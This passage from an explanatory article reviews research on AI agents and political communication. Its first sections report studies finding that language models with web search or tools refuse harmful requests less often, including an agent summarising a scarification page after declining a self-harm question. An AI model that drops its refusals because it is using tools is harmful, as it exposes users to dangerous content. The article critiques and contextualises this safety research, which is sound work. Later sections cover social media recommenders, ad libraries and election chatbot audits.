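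Bias scores, on which 5 is best, often fell more steeply. On one test, Gemma dropped from 4.83 without search to 2.22 with Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini from 4.28 to 3.54. These scores are harder to interpret because the researchers changed the questions. The original test describes a man and a woman who are late for a meeting and asks which of them is the secretary, a question with no right answer. A search engine cannot help with an invented scene, so the team asked instead whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries, which is a factual question that employment statistics can answer.

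In one of the paper's examples, the researchers asked who was more likely to suffer domestic violence, and the Wikipedia agent replied that most victims were women, citing the World Health Organization. The researchers present this as an example of bias but acknowledge that statistics support the answer. Some of the measured bias may therefore be accurate reporting, so the two harm tests are better evidence of a loss of safety.

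### Two claims that go too far

In their abstract, Yu and colleagues write that agents built on aligned models "often behave more unsafely than uncensored models without retrieval". On the bias tests, the agents refused less often than the uncensored versions in 14 of 24 comparisons. On the harm tests, they refused less often in none of the 24 comparisons and had lower safety scores in only two, both involving Mistral. In a supplementary experiment, however, a Llama agent that searched Wikipedia by similarity of meaning refused fewer harmful requests than uncensored Llama.

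Even the bias result is less striking than it sounds, because some uncensored models still refused most questions. In one bias test, uncensored Mistral declined 93 per cent of the questions, against 95 per cent for the original. The first version of the study, which Yu and Papakyriakopoulos (2025) presented at a workshop, used more cautious wording. *Safety Devolution in AI Agents* described aligned models with web access as performing "comparably to uncensored models".

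The other claim is that safety prompts fail. The researchers told agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching, and to check their answers afterwards. These instructions raised the refusal rate in 50 of 60 comparisons. In some cases they almost restored the rate the model had without search. Llama with Wikipedia rose from 86 to 97 per cent on the unsafe requests in the table, one point below its rate without search. In other cases the instructions had no effect or lowered the rate, as when GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia fell from 85 to 76 per cent. Safety prompts are easy to add and often useful, but a developer cannot rely on them without testing each agent.

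### Why search weakens refusals, and whether it still does

Yu and colleagues looked for the cause by varying how much a Llama agent retrieved from Wikipedia. Retrieving a single document made the agent refuse less often, and retrieving many more made little further difference. Better search did not restore safety. On 250 harmless prompts, web access had no significant effect on the safety score. The researchers suggest that an agent treats a request as a task of gathering and summarising information, or that the instruction to search and answer crowds out its safety training. For example, Llama declined to answer a question about self-harm, but with web access it found and summarised a page about scarification as a form of body art.

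Their experiments could not separate the effect of the retrieved text from that of the instructions to use a tool. More recently, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) helped separate the two in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. They gave models harmful requests with pictures and tools for examining the pictures. In one test, they replaced a zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image unchanged. The models failed to refuse about equally often with either tool (34.0 and 34.2 per cent), which suggests that using a tool can weaken refusals whatever the tool returns.

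Content may still matter when an agent searches the web. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found that relevant web pages made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, even when the pages warned against the behaviour. These cautionary pages raised the average harmfulness of answers by about 25 per cent compared with no retrieval.

The models in the Munich study were small and are now old, so its exact percentages are a poor guide to current products. The researchers also tested larger versions of Gemma and concluded that the gap persists with size, although the results show that it shrinks considerably. With Wikipedia access, the refusal rate on the unsafe requests fell by 31 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter version, but by only 6 points in the 27-billion-parameter version. They also tested Operator, a commercial OpenAI agent, which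 refused 79 per cent of these requests, compared with 97 per cent for a model without tools. Operator is a separate product with its own instructions, so search alone may not account for the difference.

Newer models show the same weakness to a smaller degree. Takehi and colleagues tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all of them failed more often to refuse requests when they had tools. The increase in the failure rate ranged from 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 20.8 to 25.5 per cent. The models used image tools, so the test was not a direct repeat of the Munich experiment, which used web search. Showing the model the original request and picture again just before its final answer reduced the failure rate by 7.6 per cent on average.

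## Political advertising, chatbots and elections

Papakyriakopoulos made his main measurements of political communication before chatbots were widely used, first as a doctoral student in Munich and then at Princeton. He studied the people who dominate discussion on social media and how platforms distribute political advertising.

### The influence of very active users

A minority of users writes most of the political comments on social media. *Distorting Political Communication* (Papakyriakopoulos, Shahrezaye and colleagues, 2019) calls the heaviest contributors hyperactive users, meaning those whose activity is disproportionately high compared with the mean. For example, if nine people write one comment each and a tenth writes 91, the mean is ten comments and the tenth person has written 91 per cent of the discussion.

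The team defined this idea mathematically for Facebook and applied the definition to German parties' posts and the comments below them. They identified what people were discussing with a topic model, software that finds words that tend to appear together. They concluded that hyperactive users became opinion leaders and influenced which topics were discussed. A party that treated the comments as a sample of public opinion would therefore have been misled.

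Other researchers found a similar concentration in data from the 2017 German election year. *Individual users' participation on political Facebook pages* covers more than 2.5 million users and 320 party pages. Many people took part only once or on a single page, while most of the comments came from a sizeable group of users who were active on many pages, including those of different parties. In *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, Iyer (2025) describes the same pattern as a frequent finding in social media research.

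In 2020, Papakyriakopoulos, Simon Hegelich and Juan Carlos Medina Serrano studied how hyperactive users affect a recommender system, which selects posts for each user. A common method, collaborative filtering, predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar histories. Someone who has liked a thousand posts can influence the patterns it learns far more than someone who has liked two, unless the developer corrects for this.

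The researchers trained several recommenders on simulated political networks. The recommendations changed depending on whether the data and the method accounted for hyperactive behaviour. The researchers also manipulated the recommendations by placing extra hyperactive users at chosen points in the network. The experiment demonstrates a weakness in these recommenders, but a simulation cannot show how easily someone could exploit it on Facebook, whose system outsiders cannot inspect. According to TUM, the journal *Online Social Networks and Media* gave the work its best paper award for 2023.

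Later audits tested real platforms using accounts created for the purpose. Democracy Reporting International's *Political Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* reviews studies from around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. Even when an account followed nobody, or engaged equally with varied political content, the platforms tended to show it more right-leaning or far-right posts. This tendency was strong on X, noticeable on TikTok and weak on Instagram. The tests show what a platform presents to a new user, but not whether hyperactive users are the reason.

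### Political ads in the 2020 US election

The platform helps choose who sees a paid ad. An advertiser selects a target group, such as women in Pennsylvania, and a way of paying. The platform's algorithm then decides which people in that group see the ad and at what price, based on competing ads and what the company knows about each user.

Facebook and Google began opening public databases of political ads (ad libraries) in 2018. In his thesis, *Multiplatform Analysis of Political Communication on Social Media*, Medina Serrano (2021) describes them as a response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which involved the personal data of millions of Facebook users. The thesis includes a study he wrote with Papakyriakopoulos and Hegelich on the libraries during the 2019 European election.

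In a later, larger study at Princeton, *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising*, Papakyriakopoulos, Tessono and colleagues (2022) collected about 867,000 ads from Facebook, Google and YouTube from the two months before the 2020 US presidential election. They included only advertisers who had spent at least $100,000, but these accounted for 65 per cent of political ads on Facebook and 83 per cent on Google and YouTube. They also gathered data on 2.7 million TikTok videos.

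Neither library alone was enough to compare the audience an advertiser targeted with the audience that saw the ad. Google published the ages, genders and places that the advertiser had chosen, but not who saw the ad. Facebook published the age, gender and state of the people who saw it, but not the advertiser's choices.

The researchers worked around this by finding ads that the Biden and Trump campaigns had run on both platforms. They matched 107 designs, which the campaigns had placed about 26,000 times on Facebook and 7,400 times on Google. They assumed that a campaign wanted to reach the same audience on both platforms, and used Google's record of the campaign's choices in place of the missing Facebook record.

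Biden's video ads had no gender targeting on Google, and their audience on Facebook was on average 53 per cent female and 45 per cent male, close to Facebook's US user base. Trump's image ads had no age limits on Google, but on Facebook people aged 45 to 54 accounted for 21 per cent of the views and, by the researchers' estimate, only 7 per cent of users. People aged 18 to 24 accounted for 6 per cent of the views and 8 per cent of users.

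The researchers attribute the age gap to Facebook's algorithm, but their evidence for this is weak. They assume equal targeting, which they themselves call a strong assumption. Facebook let campaigns upload lists of people to target and find others who resembled them, so the Trump campaign may have chosen an older audience itself. The user figures also look doubtful, because the three age groups compared (18 to 24, 25 to 34 and 45 to 54) add up to only 28 per cent of American Facebook users, which would leave nearly three quarters in the remaining groups. A firmer test would be to buy identical ads with known targeting and record who sees them.

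The study has better evidence that the libraries left out important information. The two campaigns placed 1,724 Spanish-language ads on Google. Most had no demographic targeting and went to areas without large Hispanic populations. A campaign is unlikely to pay to show Spanish ads to people who cannot read them, so the campaigns probably used other criteria that the library omitted, such as keywords or the subject of a web page.

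The team also opened advertiser accounts and asked the platforms to estimate the reach of hypothetical ads at different budgets. If the library's description of a real ad was complete, the ad's cost per view should have fallen within the estimated range. On Facebook, more than 27 per cent of the ads shown across the whole country to all ages and genders fell outside that range. On Google the figure was about 2 per cent, but Google reported costs and views in bands so wide that they may have concealed larger gaps. For example, an ad that reached 500 people for $5 had the same entry as one that reached 9,000 for $90. The researchers call the exercise illustrative, because they did not obtain their estimates at the time of the election and prices may have differed.

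They also compared the platforms with American broadcasters, which must follow federal rules on the rates they charge candidates. Trump's ads cost more per view than Biden's on Facebook and less on Google. The campaigns may have bought different audiences at different times, so the price differences do not prove favouritism. But outsiders who can see only the ad libraries could not rule it out, which is a reason for the platforms to publish more.

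### Identical ads, different decisions

The study's findings on moderation are its most convincing. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues identified ads that the platforms had removed and searched for others with the same content. The view counts below are estimates, because the platforms published only ranges.

| Platform | Share of political ads removed | Removed designs with copies still running | Views of removed ads | Views of identical ads left up |
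|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.2% | 51% | 200 million | 440 million |
| Google | 13.3% | 75% | 700 million | 1.1 billion |
| YouTube | 4.5% | 65% | 900 million | 1.2 billion |

In total, the platforms left up 11,549 ads that were identical to ones they had removed. Some of these decisions may have been correct, since Facebook, for instance, could disable an ad regardless of its content if the advertiser had not completed its authorisation process. But the libraries did not include reasons for removals, so outsiders could not tell a justified difference from a mistake. Google also replaced the content of removed ads with a red banner, so the researchers could study most of these ads only because they had already saved copies.

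TikTok banned political ads but still carried a great deal of campaigning. The researchers linked eight of the 96 political influencers in the study directly to political organisations and found 18 asking for donations. TikTok put an election notice on 48 per cent of videos with political hashtags, but it sometimes labelled one of a user's election videos and not another. It was less likely to put the notice on videos by popular creators.

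### What has changed since 2022

In a 2021 essay, Papakyriakopoulos argued that companies' secrecy about their systems hinders audits, and that regulation limits what platforms can offer campaigns. He gave the example of Facebook, which let American campaigns target people by their inferred political preferences but could not do so in Europe because of data protection law.

European law has since addressed several of the study's complaints. The Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, requires them to keep a public repository of all ads, showing the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. When a platform removes an ad for breaking the law or its own rules, the repository must give the reasons. An EU regulation on political advertising took full effect in October 2025 and requires further details, including the amount paid. Google and Meta,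 Facebook's parent company, stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than comply. Campaigns there can still use ordinary posts and influencers, as they did on TikTok in 2020.

*Individual users' participation on political Facebook pages* notes that newer restrictions on access to user data make it impossible to collect the kind of data it used. Researchers could therefore no longer repeat the work on hyperactive users in the same way.

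### Auditing what a chatbot tells voters

A political ad has fixed wording and a sponsor, and it may be listed in an ad library. A chatbot writes each answer for one person, and someone else who asks the same question may get a different one. The developer can also update the model at any time without telling users. Auditors therefore have to create their own record of a chatbot's answers, similar to what an ad library provides for ads.

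The first requirement is a fixed list of questions, so that a change in the answers does not simply reflect a change in wording. The auditor also has to ask each question repeatedly. If a chatbot gives a wrong registration deadline with probability p, the chance of seeing the error at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an error appears in 10 per cent of runs, 20 runs have an 88 per cent chance of catching it at least once. The auditor should repeat the questions for several user profiles, such as a Democrat and a Republican, and on several dates, because both the model and the correct answers may change during a campaign. The record should include the model version and whether the model could search the web, since web search can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. For factual questions, the auditor needs an answer key based on information from election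 offices on the same day.

Papakyriakopoulos's experience with advertising is relevant to this work. His Munich group lists the political use of algorithms among its research topics, but it does not appear to have published an audit of generative AI in campaigns or elections. The events TUM lists for the group up to April 2026 include workshops on personalised language models and on AI agents at work, but none on AI in elections.

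Cen, Ilyas and colleagues at Stanford and MIT carried out an audit of this kind in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). They wrote 573 questions in 22 versions each, for a total of 12,606. Some versions added a statement such as "I am a Democrat", and others asked the model to explain its reasoning. The researchers put the questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They separated questions whose answers should stay the same throughout the campaign from those whose answers might change with events. If answers to the first kind changed, the model had probably changed.

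The answers drifted over time and sometimes shifted abruptly. Some shifts coincided with announced updates, but others had no known explanation. All the models the researchers analysed changed their answers to some degree in response to demographic statements, Gemini models most, GPT models least and Claude models in between. An audit using a single profile can therefore miss what other voters see. These differences are not necessarily political bias, since a useful answer may take account of who is asking.

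Many models declined to predict the winner, so Cen and colleagues inferred predictions from their answers about exit polls. In a simplified case with two candidates, suppose a model estimates that 70 per cent of Harris voters, 20 per cent of Trump voters and 50 per cent of all voters hold some opinion. If h is Harris's share of the vote, then

70h + 20(1 − h) = 50,

which gives h = 0.6, a Harris win. Other exit poll questions implied a Trump win, so the models' answers did not amount to a consistent forecast.

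The study's main strength is its public set of daily answers, which nobody could have collected afterwards. Because the questions were fixed, the researchers could not follow up a worrying answer to see how much worse it could get. They also queried the models automatically and gave some of them search through third-party tools, so voters using the ordinary apps may have seen different answers. The study's models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

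Cen and colleagues also cite surveys in which chatbots often answered election questions incorrectly and misquoted their own sources. Factual errors can matter more than a change of tone, because a voter who relies on the wrong registration deadline may lose the chance to vote.

### AI content made by campaigns

Campaigns also use generative AI to write and illustrate their own material, and ad libraries are of limited help in finding it. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, note that researchers cannot automatically search Meta's and Google's libraries for digitally altered material, so earlier studies checked small samples by hand.

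Gueorguieva and her co-authors instead collected text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of candidates for US federal, state and local office. Their dataset covers 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025, but the team could not find a website or X account for many of them. They used detection software to estimate how much of the material was AI-generated. Detectable AI content increased significantly over the period, and campaigns often did not disclose their use of it. Incumbents' campaigns produced less of it than challengers' did.

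These figures are estimates, because detectors sometimes flag human writing and miss AI writing. If 30 of 1,000 texts were AI-generated and the detector caught them all but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, about a quarter of the flagged texts would be human. A constant rate of false flags would inflate the total but could not by itself produce the rise over time. The team also excluded texts too short for the detector, so the results provide little evidence about brief posts.

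Twenty-six states passed laws on AI in elections between 2019 and 2025, with little apparent effect on the amount of AI content. Gueorguieva and colleagues report in their abstract that there was no measurable difference between candidates in states with and without such laws, but in their introduction they report modestly less AI content in states with laws for federal races, though not for state and municipal ones. Most of these laws cover only "materially deceptive" material, and a campaign that uses AI to draft an ordinary policy page usually has nothing to disclose, so neither result shows that candidates are breaking the law. The researchers propose better labelling by platforms and a requirement for campaigns to report what they spend on AI, although spending reports would miss campaigns that use free tools.
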